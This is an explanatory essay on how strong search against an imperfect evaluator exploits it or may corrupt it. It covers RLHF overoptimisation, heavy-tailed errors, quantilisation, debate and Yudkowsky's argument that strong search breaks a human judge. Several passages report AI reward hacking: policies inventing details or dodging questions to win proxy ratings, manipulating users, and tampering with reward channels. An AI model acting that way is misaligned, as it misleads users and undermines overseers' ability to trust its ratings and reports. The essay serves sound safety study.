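# Can strong optimisation against an imperfect evaluator damage the evaluator itself?

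## Exploited or corrupted: two ways an evaluator can fail under search

Many AI systems learn or work by searching for outputs that an evaluator rates highly. The search repeatedly proposes outputs, such as essays, programs or plans, and keeps the ones with the highest ratings. The evaluator can be a person who reads the outputs, a model trained to predict that person's ratings, or the same model that wrote the outputs. Engineers use this method when people can recognise a good output but can't write down a formula for one. A query is anything the search gives the evaluator to answer or rate.

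A search for high ratings tends to collect outputs that the evaluator has overrated, which is well known in machine learning. It is less settled whether the search can also change the evaluator, so that it then gives worse answers even to ordinary queries. Such damage would be more serious than a single wrong rating because it would make the evaluator's later ratings unreliable, including those people would use to detect the damage.

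### Training on human feedback

The best-known case of the arrangement is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning a system tries actions, and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, took the reward from people's choices, using simulated robots and Atari games. Their method runs as a loop:

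1. The policy, which is the system under training, acts in its environment, and the method picks out pairs of clips one to two seconds long.
2. A person looks at each pair and says which clip is better.
3. A second system, the reward model, learns to predict those choices.
4. The policy trains to score highly on the reward model, and clips of its new behaviour go back to the person.

The reward model gives each clip a total score, on the assumption that these scores predict which clip a person will prefer. If clips A and B score r(A) and r(B), the predicted chance that the person prefers A is e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)). Equal scores mean even odds, and a one-point lead for A means a chance of about 73%. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted chances fit the choices people made. Christiano and colleagues needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions, and the reward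 model supplied the feedback for the rest.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to GPT-3. Forty contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs. The team then trained a reward model on the rankings and trained the policy against it. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as now one part of a longer process that also includes training on example answers and on tasks where a program can check the result. He also calls its reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

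At the end of the loop, the policy's outputs go back to the person for new comparisons. When Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons only at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and it kept rallies going indefinitely. The reward model had learned from the agent's early play and captured only part of the goal. New comparisons of the policy's current behaviour correct this kind of error. Through them, the search can also affect the evaluator, because the policy's outputs determine what the person sees and what the next reward model learns from.

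### Proxy, true value and strength of search

The evaluator gives each output x a rating U(x), called the proxy, which should track the output's true value, V(x). Nobody observes V in real training. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) model this situation in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their model, human preferences follow a hidden "gold" reward, and the trainers fit a proxy to a limited number of comparisons. The policy then maximises the proxy within a limit on how far it can move from its starting point. To study the gap between U and V, experimenters need an observable V. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, obtained one by using a large reward model in place of the human and training smaller reward models on its choices.

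Optimisation strength is how hard the search selects for high U. The simplest search, best-of-n, draws n candidates and keeps the one with the highest rating, so n itself is a measure of strength. Another is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the probability distribution of the policy's outputs after optimisation is from the distribution before. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 nats for a thousand candidates and about 10 for sixty thousand, so a large increase in search adds little divergence. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces far more divergence than best-of-n in reaching similar ratings. The divergence is therefore useful for comparing weak and strong runs of one method, but is a poor way to compare different methods.

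An adversarial input is one, found or built, that a system gets wrong even though it does well on ordinary inputs. Such inputs can be very simple. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) showed that strong language models acting as judges could reward an "answer" consisting of a single colon.

### Two kinds of failure

An exploited evaluator U is a fixed function with wrong values at some inputs. The search finds those inputs and returns them as its best results. U(x) stays the same for every x, no matter how many queries the search sends.

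Corruption, unlike exploitation, requires the evaluator to have a state that queries can alter. In a person, the state consists of memories, beliefs, moods and habits of judgement. In a model, it may be the weights, the data for the next round of training, or notes that carry over from one query to the next. The rating can be written as U(x; θ), where θ is the state and each query moves θ a little. The evaluator is corrupted when this movement makes it less reliable on later queries. An evaluator also needs a state that can change in order to learn from corrections, so having one is not in itself a defect.

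Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use the same notation for a human evaluator, with θ standing for anything in the person's mind that affects the rating. In their toy example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user, Bob. In his natural state, Bob rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at +100. If the system's total score is the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them, its best policy over any run longer than two steps is to influence him every time. So a search can score higher by changing its evaluator, provided later ratings count towards its score. Counting only the immediate rating removes that gain, although Carroll and colleagues show that short horizons can create other incentives to influence the evaluator. A search may also change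 its evaluator as a side effect, without gaining from it.

The word "corrupted" is also hard to apply in this example because the new Bob endorses what happened to him. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that looks desirable, as when a person comes to like something worthwhile. The mathematics alone therefore doesn't distinguish damage from growth, which is why the definition here refers to reliability about a fixed true value V. The definition fits best where V doesn't depend on the evaluator's opinion, as with the answer to a sum or the safety of a bridge, and it fits matters of pure taste poorly.

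The distinction can also be blurred by describing any evaluator with memory as a fixed function of its whole query history. On that description, nothing ever corrupts the evaluator; it only has wrong values for some histories. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) calls what its models did to simulated users "feedback gaming" and reserves "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to the user, while granting that the mathematics would allow either reading.

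Researchers can usually distinguish exploitation from corruption by testing the evaluator before and after the search on ordinary queries that have known answers and are kept out of the search. If the evaluator does as well as before on these queries and badly only on what the search produced, the search has exploited it. If it does worse on these queries too, and nothing else explains the drop, the search has corrupted it. Both can happen in one run. Human evaluators remember questions and get tired, so testing them requires matched questions and a comparison group.

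A capable system might also seize the rating channel, for example by breaking into the computer that stores the scores and writing in the maximum. This is neither exploitation nor corruption, and the argument that follows leaves it aside. The evaluator's judgement may still be sound, but it no longer determines the score. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) mentions a real bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code from inside the game, which a capable agent could use to set its own score. The paper uses "reward tampering" for a wider class that includes both seizing the rating channel and interfering with the feedback that trains a reward function; the second overlaps with corruption as defined here. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a better reward model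 would in principle cure exploitation, whereas tampering may call for more secure software and hardware.

### One task, three evaluators

Suppose a town wants advice on whether to repair an old bridge or replace it. A search generates reports, an evaluator scores each out of 100, and a report's true value is how well its advice would serve the town. Suppose also that the evaluator overrates reports that state a precise figure for the remaining life of the steel, whether or not the figure has any basis.

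**A person.** A council officer reads the reports. The search soon finds her weakness, and reports that promise "eleven more years" rise to the top. So far this is exploitation. But after seeing the same figure in forty reports, she may take it for an established fact and mark down an honest report that admits nobody has measured the corrosion, which she would have marked fairly in the first week. Her beliefs would then have changed, and perhaps also her idea of a good report and her trust in the source. The town has no copy of her earlier judgment to restore. It can show her the survey data and hope she revises her view, but she'll weigh the data using the same beliefs that need correcting. Or it can bring in a colleague who hasn't read the reports and so is undamaged, but who probably shares the original weakness.

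**A frozen reward model.** The town trains a model on the officer's early comparisons and then stops updating it. This model has the same weakness, and the search finds it just as easily. But further queries don't change the mark it gives any report. If the "eleven years" report earns 91 today, it will still earn 91 after a million more queries. The town has no earlier version to restore because the original model is still running.

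Under exploitation, the mix of queries changes, and this can look very much like damage to the evaluator. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained language models on their own verdicts about grade-school mathematics problems, in a format that held back step-by-step reasoning. The share of answers that passed the judge rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while the share that was correct stayed at about 0.20. Either a worse judge or more convincing wrong answers could explain those figures. Zhou therefore froze the judge as it was before training and had it mark wrong answers from before and after. For one of the models, the frozen judge accepted 65% of the early wrong answers and 89% of the later ones. This is a clear case of exploitation, because the judge's weights were identical both times.

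The freeze seldom lasts, however, because feedback training needs fresh comparisons, and whoever supplies them uses their current judgement. If the officer now believes in the eleven years, the next reward model will learn to reflect that belief. The town can go back to the old file, but that would also bring back the file's old weakness.

When one model writes reports, marks them and trains on the marks, an update meant to produce more reports like the winners may also change how the model marks, because the same weights do both jobs. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*, separated these two effects by experiment. They falsified some of a model's verdicts on its own answers, gave two runs the same first update, and then froze the judge in one of them. In one comparison, the false marks harmed both runs, but answer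 quality then fell by a further 12.8 points where the judge kept changing and by 0.1 where it was frozen. Nearly all of the later decline therefore came from changes in the judge.

Unlike the officer, this evaluator can be restored exactly from a backup, if the operators saved one. Because the same model writes and judges, restoring it also discards whatever the writer has learned since, unless the operators keep the new model as the writer and use the old copy only as a judge. They must also know which copy predates the damage, and the model's own marks are poor evidence for that. If the false marks are still in the training data, another round of training can bring the damage back.

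### The question as a chain of claims

To say that strong optimisation damages the evaluator, and that the damage lasts, is to make four claims:

1. Search finds errors: selecting hard for high ratings turns up inputs that the evaluator overrates.
2. Some of those errors alter the evaluator, so that it becomes less reliable on other queries as well.
3. The alteration persists after the search stops.
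4. Learning does not repair it: corrected labels, new evidence or retraining fail to bring the evaluator back, or come too late.

The claims need separate evidence, and support for one is easily mistaken for support for all. The easiest to demonstrate is that search finds errors. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an automatic optimiser that discovered a model judge was sensitive to certain keywords, though nothing in the optimiser's history suggested this. The score rose from 23.1% to 80.0% without a matching gain in quality. Results of this kind, however many there are, don't show whether the judge itself changed. If an evaluator is truly frozen, search can exploit its errors but cannot change it, however strong the search is.

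Whether an error persists depends on how the evaluator stores its state. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated world in which the distance between two blocks records the agent's reward, and the agent can push either block. If it pushes the offset block, the next reward puts that block back in its proper place, and the error disappears. If it pushes the base block, the system keeps placing the offset block relative to the base's original position, so every later reading is wrong. The two pushes look much alike from outside. A false belief is like the first push if the officer drops it as soon as she sees the survey, and like the second if it changes how she reads surveys.

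Whether learning repairs the damage depends partly on speed. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research nonprofit FAR.AI grants that a human overseer's corrections can limit the exploitation of a reward model, but warns that the system in training may find new errors faster than a person can correct them. This warning assumes that the overseer's judgement stays intact. If the search also impairs that judgement, the corrections will be less accurate as well as late, and making more of them may not help.

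## How selecting for high ratings selects for errors

Simple arithmetic explains why a search for high ratings collects an evaluator's mistakes. Write the rating of an output x as

U(x) = V(x) + D(x),

where V is the true value and D is the evaluator's error, positive when it overrates x. For the council officer judging bridge reports, D includes the extra marks that a report earns by stating a precise figure for the life of the steel. A report can reach 91 on merit, on unearned marks or on a mixture, and a search that sees only U has no way to separate them. It therefore selects for high V and high D at once. This holds even for a frozen evaluator; whether a strong search also breaks the person who gives the ratings is a further claim.

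### When more search still helps

How much of each part the search gets depends on how V and D vary. Suppose they are independent, and each follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0. Among outputs with rating u, the average true value is then

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(D)).

If true value and error both have variance 1, an output with a rating of 3 has a true value of 1.5 and an error of 1.5 on average. Extreme values are rare, so a true value of 1.5 with an error of 1.5 is about nine times as likely as a true value of 3 with no error. If the error has variance 10 and the true value still has variance 1, an output with a rating of 11 has, on average, a true value of only 1 and an error of 10.

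Even that output is better than a random one, whose average true value is 0. Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general version of the formula and conclude that if all errors were of this kind, searching harder would keep raising true value along with the rating. The true value would just be lower than the rating. In their experiments the true reward eventually fell, so real errors must break one of the assumptions.

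A large error can also be harmless. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes an evaluator that adds the same constant to every rating. It still ranks outputs in order of their true value, so the search picks the same winner as it would without the error. The damage comes from error that differs between outputs, especially where it is largest among the top ratings.

### Unreliable regions and heavy tails

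Suppose that the true value V has variance 1 everywhere, and that the error also has variance 1 for 99% of outputs. For the other 1%, which might be outputs in an unusual style, the error has variance 100. Keeping only outputs rated above 2 works well. About 5% of the selected outputs come from the unreliable region, and the average true value of the whole selection is about 1.3. With a threshold of 5, about 94% come from the unreliable region, and the average true value drops to about 0.3. The evaluator is the same in both cases, but the higher threshold selects mostly outputs from the region where its ratings are least accurate.

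Something similar happens when the error has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if V and D are independent and D has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average V falls back to that of an unselected output as the required U rises. When a sum of heavy-tailed quantities is huge, it is usually because one term is huge, so a huge U is strong evidence of a huge D and almost no evidence about V. If instead the tail of D falls faster than any exponential, and V has no upper limit, the average V rises without limit.

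A numerical example of best-of-n shows how gains turn into losses. Suppose the evaluator wildly overrates 1 output in 10,000 and rates the rest exactly right. Suppose also that true value follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the overrated outputs are of ordinary quality. The chance that n candidates include at least one overrated output is 1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

| Candidates (n) | Chance of meeting an overrated output | Average true value of the winner |
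|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1% | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 1.4 |
| 100,000 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

The average peaks at roughly 900 candidates. Beyond that, adding candidates barely improves the best correctly rated output but greatly raises the chance that an overrated one wins. Ordinary testing would probably miss the flaw, since a check on 1,000 random outputs has less than a one in ten chance of including an example of it.

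A search that builds its candidates instead of drawing them at random may find a rare flaw sooner. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes an optimiser that rewrote a model judge's instructions to bring its scores for software closer to reference scores on a five-point scale. In an early prototype, the optimiser replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge then returned prose without any scores, and the surrounding software recorded each missing score as 3. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual 4s and 5s, the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system therefore promoted the empty rubric as its best version, though few people would have thought to include such a rubric in a test set.

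Assuming that V and D are independent is also generous. An evaluator may overrate outputs because it ignores something valuable, which the search can then sacrifice. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth gives a small example in which true value is the sum of happiness x and beauty y, and resources limit the two by 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. The proxy counts only happiness, so maximising it drives beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25. Someone who began with 3 of each sees total value fall from 6 to about 4.25, though someone who began with 2 of each gains slightly. Neth uses the case to challenge an earlier theorem that seemed to show such losses were general. The theorem guarantees harm only if the neglected feature can fall far enough, and here beauty cannot fall below zero.

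### What the measured curves show

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall in 2022. Their stand-in for the human had 6 billion parameters, and their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Writing d for the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, they found that the true reward followed these curves:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

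Here α sets how fast true reward first rises, and β sets how strongly further optimisation counts against it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The team chose this formula using searches of up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for searches of up to 60,000. Reward models trained on more data gave better results and were exploited less, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. The team was surprised to find that a larger policy did not exploit the proxy more. Its true reward peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller policy's.

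Later work found that the hump is common but not universal. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible shapes: true reward may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that training methods without a separate reward model degrade similarly under strong optimisation. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

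How far a search can safely go depends on how much data the evaluator was trained on. Aouad and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model where true values follow a normal distribution, the achievable gain grows only as the square root of min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and K is the divergence the policy is allowed. Because the smaller quantity sets the limit, K should grow with log M. A smaller K wastes information in the data, and a larger one risks over-optimising. They tested the dependence on M using 600 to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model supplying the true values. In their main test, the peak gain followed √log M closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted badly (R² = 0.571). Gains therefore grow slowly with data, since five hundred times as many comparisons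 raise √log M only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, measured what share of the rise in the proxy rating has no matching rise in true reward. They used policies and proxies of one to two billion parameters and treated the average of two larger reward models as the true reward. By the end of reinforcement learning, the unmatched share was between 41% and 66%, depending on the models. In one run it climbed from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. True reward levelled off and ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Training the proxy on more data also helped here. With best-of-64, the unmatched share fell from 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons to 17% for those trained on 80,000.

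The same experiments show that optimisation increases errors an evaluator can't detect only if making them raises the rating. Neither of the two proxies used in reinforcement learning could check facts, but one gave higher ratings to confident detail and the other to apparent diligence. Policies trained against the first invented details about nonexistent laws, novels and companies in 97% to 100% of tests. Policies trained against the second mostly explained how to look up facts instead of stating them, leaving 67% of plain questions unanswered in one case and 98% in the other. Neither proxy penalised agreement with a user's wrong suggestion, but such agreement did not increase, because the proxies didn't reward it either.

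All these studies treat a larger model's ratings as the truth when judging the proxy's, which may make the curves look better than they should. If the larger model shares a mistake with the proxy, exploiting that mistake counts as real improvement. Wang and colleagues checked the larger model's ratings against judges from an unrelated model family, which agreed with them on about 86% of pairs. That is reassuring on the whole, though it doesn't rule out mistakes that all the models share.

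### The errors that reviewers miss

When people are the evaluators, the errors that survive selection are the ones they tend to overlook. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply this point to AI safety research done by AI systems. They focus on research questions where human judgement is systematically flawed, such as whether an experiment on a small model provides any evidence about a much more capable one. Training on reviewers' approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves, or even rewards, the ones they don't.

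Suppose that of 1,000 research reports, 100 contain an obvious mistake and another 100 contain a subtle one. Reviewers catch 90% of the obvious mistakes and 10% of the subtle ones, and reject those reports. That leaves 10 obvious mistakes and 90 subtle ones, half as many mistakes as before. But a second review of the same quality would catch only 18 of the remaining 100, whereas the first caught 100 out of 200. Anyone who judged the research by how few mistakes the second review found would think it much better than it is.

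Human researchers also write for reviewers' approval, so the paper compares AI research with human research rather than with perfection. It argues that training optimises for approval harder than a human career does, and that AI systems also make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. In most sciences, later experiments expose the errors that reviewers miss. The paper argues that safety research may not get that chance, because a wrong conclusion could lead people to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the mistake. This is a forecast, and the paper acknowledges that many of the mistakes current models make in research are still fairly easy to catch. The argument is stronger the more the research relies on reviewers' flawed judgement. When a computer can check a proof, optimisation can't exploit a reviewer's mistakes about whether the proof is valid, although someone still has to decide whether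 the theorem is the right one.

### Small errors everywhere, or small errors on average

Some evaluators can withstand any amount of search. Suppose that the evaluator's error is never larger than ε, in either direction, for any output at all. Let x* be the output with the highest true value and x̂ the one with the highest rating. Then

V(x̂) ≥ U(x̂) − ε ≥ U(x*) − ε ≥ V(x*) − 2ε.

The first step holds because the evaluator overrates x̂ by at most ε, the second because x̂ has the highest rating, and the third because the evaluator underrates x* by at most ε. So x̂ is at most 2ε worse than x*, and it is that much worse only when the evaluator overrates x̂ by ε and underrates x* by ε. If the council officer is never wrong by more than 3 marks, then even when the search covers every possible report, the one it picks is at most 6 marks worse than the best.

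Nobody can offer this guarantee for a person or a large neural network, because it covers every possible input. Tests can estimate the average error over some distribution of inputs, but a small average still allows large errors on rare inputs. An output that occurs with probability p can have an error of ε/p without raising the average above ε. For example, an average error of 0.01 marks allows an error of 100 marks on one report in 10,000, and a search for the highest rating will pick that report if it can find it. Training lowers the average error on sampled inputs, but the search's loss, or regret, depends on the error at the output it chooses.

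In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study agents that maximise a fixed score for outcomes. They call a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold, which they set no higher than what an agent could achieve knowing nothing about its environment or what people want. They prove that, under certain conditions, a capable enough agent ends up below this threshold unless the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. For example, a robot with random, untrained controls falls over and does no harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score rearranges the world into something unrecognisable. The proof assumes that almost all outcomes are nearly worthless compared with the present, so someone who doubts this can accept the mathematics and reject the conclusion. The paper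 also shows that, under the same conditions, limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces outcomes of real value.

### Limiting the selection

If an evaluator's average error is small, limiting the search can guarantee that the average error at the winning output is small too. Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the original distribution. If the average size of the error under that distribution is ε, the average size of the error at the winning output is therefore at most nε. With ε at 0.01 marks, the bound is 1 mark for a search of 100 candidates. For 10,000 candidates it is 100 marks, which gives no protection on a 100-mark scale.

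Quantilisation applies such a limit directly. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New paper* (2015) announced the idea, which came from its researcher Jessica Taylor. It illustrated the problem with an agent that is told to make money on the stock market and ignores whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider fairly safe, such as the actions a human would take. It ranks them by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximiser. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times the harm that distribution would cause. If the base distribution produces a disastrous action once in 10,000 times, a quantiliser with q = 1% produces one at most once in 100.

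Whether once in 100 is acceptable depends on the disaster, and a system that acts thousands of times a day would soon cause it. The method also can't reliably find results much rarer than the top fraction of what the base distribution already produces, and those rare results are what make strong search attractive. A smaller q makes the search more powerful but also riskier, and choosing q well requires some knowledge of the errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* reports the same difficulty with best-of-n, where optimising past a threshold lowers true reward. It recommends softer sampling methods that operators can tune to stay below that threshold.

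To limit selection, reinforcement learning from human feedback usually maximises the average rating minus a penalty, which is β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original policy. The best policy multiplies the original probability of each output by e^(U/β), where U is the output's rating, and rescales, so a smaller β means stronger selection. Kwa and colleagues show that the penalty works if the errors are independent of true value and both have light tails. In that case, if true value has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises average true value without limit.

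Under heavy-tailed errors the penalty can fail completely. Suppose that under the original policy the chance of a rating above t is 1/t². A new policy behaves almost exactly as before, but once in 100,000 times it produces an output rated above a million. Its average rating rises by about 10 or more, but its divergence from the original policy is only about 0.00015 nats, so the penalty is tiny. If the chance of a rating above t fell as e^(−t) instead, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats. With a heavy tail, extreme ratings are common enough under the original policy that making them a little more common adds little divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can in this way reach any average rating with a divergence as close to zero as one likes, while its true value is no higher than the original policy's.

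The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them, and a limit on the highest possible rating rules them out. The evidence on current reward models is also mildly encouraging. Kwa and colleagues found that the ratings one open model gave to 16,000 texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. They also searched directly for texts with very high ratings. Using the highest-rated one 1% of the time would have added 13.35 nats of divergence and raised the rating by only about 0.03. Because these tests examined ratings, they give only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors. Kwa and colleagues also doubt that errors are independent of true value, which their reassuring result for light-tailed errors assumes.

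In practice the penalty seems to work mainly by stopping the policy early. Gao and colleagues found that true reward at any given distance from the starting policy was no better with the penalty than without it. Wang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off of true reward in their runs to their penalty, and loosening it did make true reward fall further from its peak. They also tried replacing the proxy with the true reward on a random sample of outputs and deducting reward for undeserved ratings. When they checked 20% of outputs and made small deductions, independent judges preferred the final policy's answers to the starting policy's 71% of the time, up from 67%. Rare checks with large deductions made almost no difference. Such checks require a better evaluator, which may not exist for the hardest questions.

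### Debate with an evaluator that is sometimes wrong

Another approach is to look for arguments that hold up even when the evaluator makes mistakes. In the AI safety method called debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a human judges only small pieces of the argument. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, assumes that human answers are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that we don't know which ones. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to refute it. Bob may choose a set of up to a fraction ε of all questions and replace the human's answer to any of them with whatever he likes.

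Bob can therefore imitate any pattern of human error that the assumption allows, including the one most harmful to Alice. If both debaters play perfectly, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up whichever ε-fraction of answers is wrong. Suppose there are a million equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overwrite 10,000 answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single answer by overwriting that answer, but an argument that reaches its conclusion by many separate routes succeeds if he can't block them all. The set of answers Bob overwrites could be far too complicated to write down, so Irving suggests using a saved copy of Bob that answers yes or no when asked whether to overwrite the answer to a given question. The copy would then be tested on random questions to check that it doesn't say yes too often. It would have to plan Bob's strategy for the whole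 debate in advance, which Irving admits could be very hard.

Irving himself points out that a fraction of questions is meaningful only relative to a particular distribution of questions. This could be the natural distribution, meaning the questions people ordinarily meet, or the induced distribution, meaning the questions that trained debaters actually put to the human. The two may be very different, because skilled debaters might concentrate on strange questions that fall almost entirely within the small fraction people get wrong. In the example above, a debate that used only 5,000 such questions could get a wrong answer every time, even though the human was right on 99% of ordinary questions. Measuring ε on the induced distribution avoids this mismatch, and researchers can learn that distribution by observing the trained debaters. But they must then assume that people are nearly always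 right about unfamiliar questions that a strong search has chosen for them, and people's record on ordinary questions is little reason to believe this.

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who commented on the proposal, asked how anyone could measure ε when many important questions have no known answers to check against. He also doubted that robust arguments exist for many questions. In his analogy, a perfect source of answers about which computer programs eventually stop replaces the human, and the debate is about one program. The relevant answers are a tiny fraction of the source's answers, so Bob can overwrite all of them. Unless Alice can prove her claim without those answers, she loses even when she is right.

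Irving replied that in some cases a larger team with more time and expertise could give better answers, which would help to estimate ε if the distribution is known. Otherwise, he suggested raising ε until the debates stop making progress on useful work and then lowering it a little, which he said "isn't amazing". This gives the most protection possible while still allowing useful work, but that may be less than safety requires. His reply does not address the analogy about programs. One could answer it by counting only questions about the program at hand, so that Bob's fraction no longer covers them all, but this requires the stronger assumption that people are reliable on that narrow subject, not just in general.

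Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, objected to treating human error as a fixed fraction. People make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated, and manipulation pushes their mistakes in a predictable direction. If he is right, ε depends partly on what the debaters have already shown the judge.

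## The argument that a strong enough search breaks the human judge

Dearnaley's objection implies that a search can make people err more often, as well as find the errors they already make. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, predicts a more drastic effect. In a comment on Ngo's forum post *Why I'm excited about Debate* (15 January 2021), he argues that a hard enough search for high ratings will "break the brain behind it".

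### The High-Rated Sentence Producer

Yudkowsky imagines an AI called the High-Rated Sentence Producer, which only outputs English sentences. A human operator rates each sentence from 1 to 100 for how good, valuable and useful it seems. The operator can type in sentences as hints about what to produce next, and the AI can watch a fixed webcam or read a stored archive of the internet.

He sets aside several ways in which it could fail. The AI has no hidden goals of its own, and it doesn't accept lower ratings now as part of a plan to seize the rating button later. It tries only to get the highest rating for the current sentence, and it can't take over the button within a single round. Yudkowsky doubts that anything much smarter than a person could do without longer-range planning, but he grants the assumption to see what would still go wrong. His answer has four steps:

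1. People can tell good arguments from bad ones, but only up to a certain strength of search for bad arguments that persuade.
2. This ability evolved in an arms race between human persuaders and human listeners, so its strength should roughly match what human persuaders could do.
3. The AI is useful only if people rate its sentences above those a person would write in its place. It must therefore search harder against the rating than a person does.
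4. If it searches hard enough, it will go beyond what human judgement can withstand.

The second step gives a reason to expect a limit but doesn't show where it is. A bridge that has only carried 20-tonne lorries may collapse at 25 tonnes or hold 60. Yudkowsky is "nearly certain" that a "sufficiently strong" search would break the human judge, but he doesn't say how strong that is. He suggests that social media may already be an example, because a large network can select for ideas that break people, much as a dense population breeds more virulent diseases. He presents this reading as arguable and gives no measurements to support it.

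The third step is also less secure than it looks. Higher ratings alone don't prove that an AI is searching harder against the judge. It could earn them by knowing more, just as a forecaster with better instruments makes better forecasts without trying any harder to please. In Yudkowsky's example, the judge comes under pressure because the AI maximises the rating, and so seeks high ratings whether or not it deserves them.

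### From a wrong rating to a damaged rater

Yudkowsky's examples from computing illustrate two meanings of "break", exploiting a system and changing it. The early search engine AltaVista ranked pages partly by how often they contained the search word, which worked until spammers filled their sales pages with words like "omelet". The spam exploited the ranking rule without changing it. In a buffer overflow attack, an oversized input spills out of its place in memory and overwrites the address that tells the program where to go next. In a Rowhammer attack, writing repeatedly to one part of memory flips a bit in a protected part nearby. Both attacks change the machine itself, so they are analogies for corruption of the evaluator.

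Someone who read the Rowhammer attack's code without knowing the trick would see no reason why it should work. By analogy, failing to think of a sentence that would damage a careful reader is only weak evidence that no such sentence exists, though it isn't evidence that one does. The main support for Yudkowsky's conclusion is the arithmetic of selecting for U when U = V + D. That arithmetic applies equally to a frozen evaluator, so it establishes exploitation but not corruption. To establish corruption, the argument needs three more premises: that damaging inputs exist, that a search for high ratings can reach them, and that the damage either raises the rating or comes with something that does.

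A mild form of the first premise is hard to deny, because people pick up false beliefs from what they read and those beliefs affect their later judgements. It is much less clear that a short text could wreck a careful reader's judgement in general.

Whether a search can find such a text depends on how the reader rates texts close to it. If each step towards the damaging message raises the rating a little, an ordinary search can reach it by following those increases. But if the message works only when every word is right, like a password, near misses earn no extra rating, and a search that learns from ratings can't detect that it is close. It would have to find the message by chance or work it out from a detailed understanding of the reader.

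The third premise rules out many kinds of damage. A report that left the council officer furious, exhausted or suspicious would make her a worse judge, but it would probably also get a low mark, so the search would avoid reports like it. The search favours damage that comes with high marks, and the most common kind is probably false belief. If the officer gives "eleven more years" a high mark because it convinces her, she now holds a false belief that can affect her later marking. A convincing falsehood therefore often exploits a human evaluator and corrupts her at the same time. The corruption may be narrow, since a false belief about steel would make her worse at marking bridge reports but wouldn't affect her arithmetic.

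### One round or many

The operator rates a sentence after reading it, so even a system that optimises only for the current rating can gain by changing her before she gives that rating. Making the change last helps the system only if later ratings count towards its score, as they did for the system that turned Bob into a conspiracy theorist. In Yudkowsky's one-round version, later ratings don't count, so lasting damage can occur only as a side effect.

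A very small gain can be enough to cause lasting damage. Suppose an honest report always earns 70 marks, and another kind earns 71 but permanently lowers the officer's standards. A one-round system sends the damaging report for the extra mark. So Yudkowsky's assumption removes the motive to cause lasting damage but doesn't rule the damage out.

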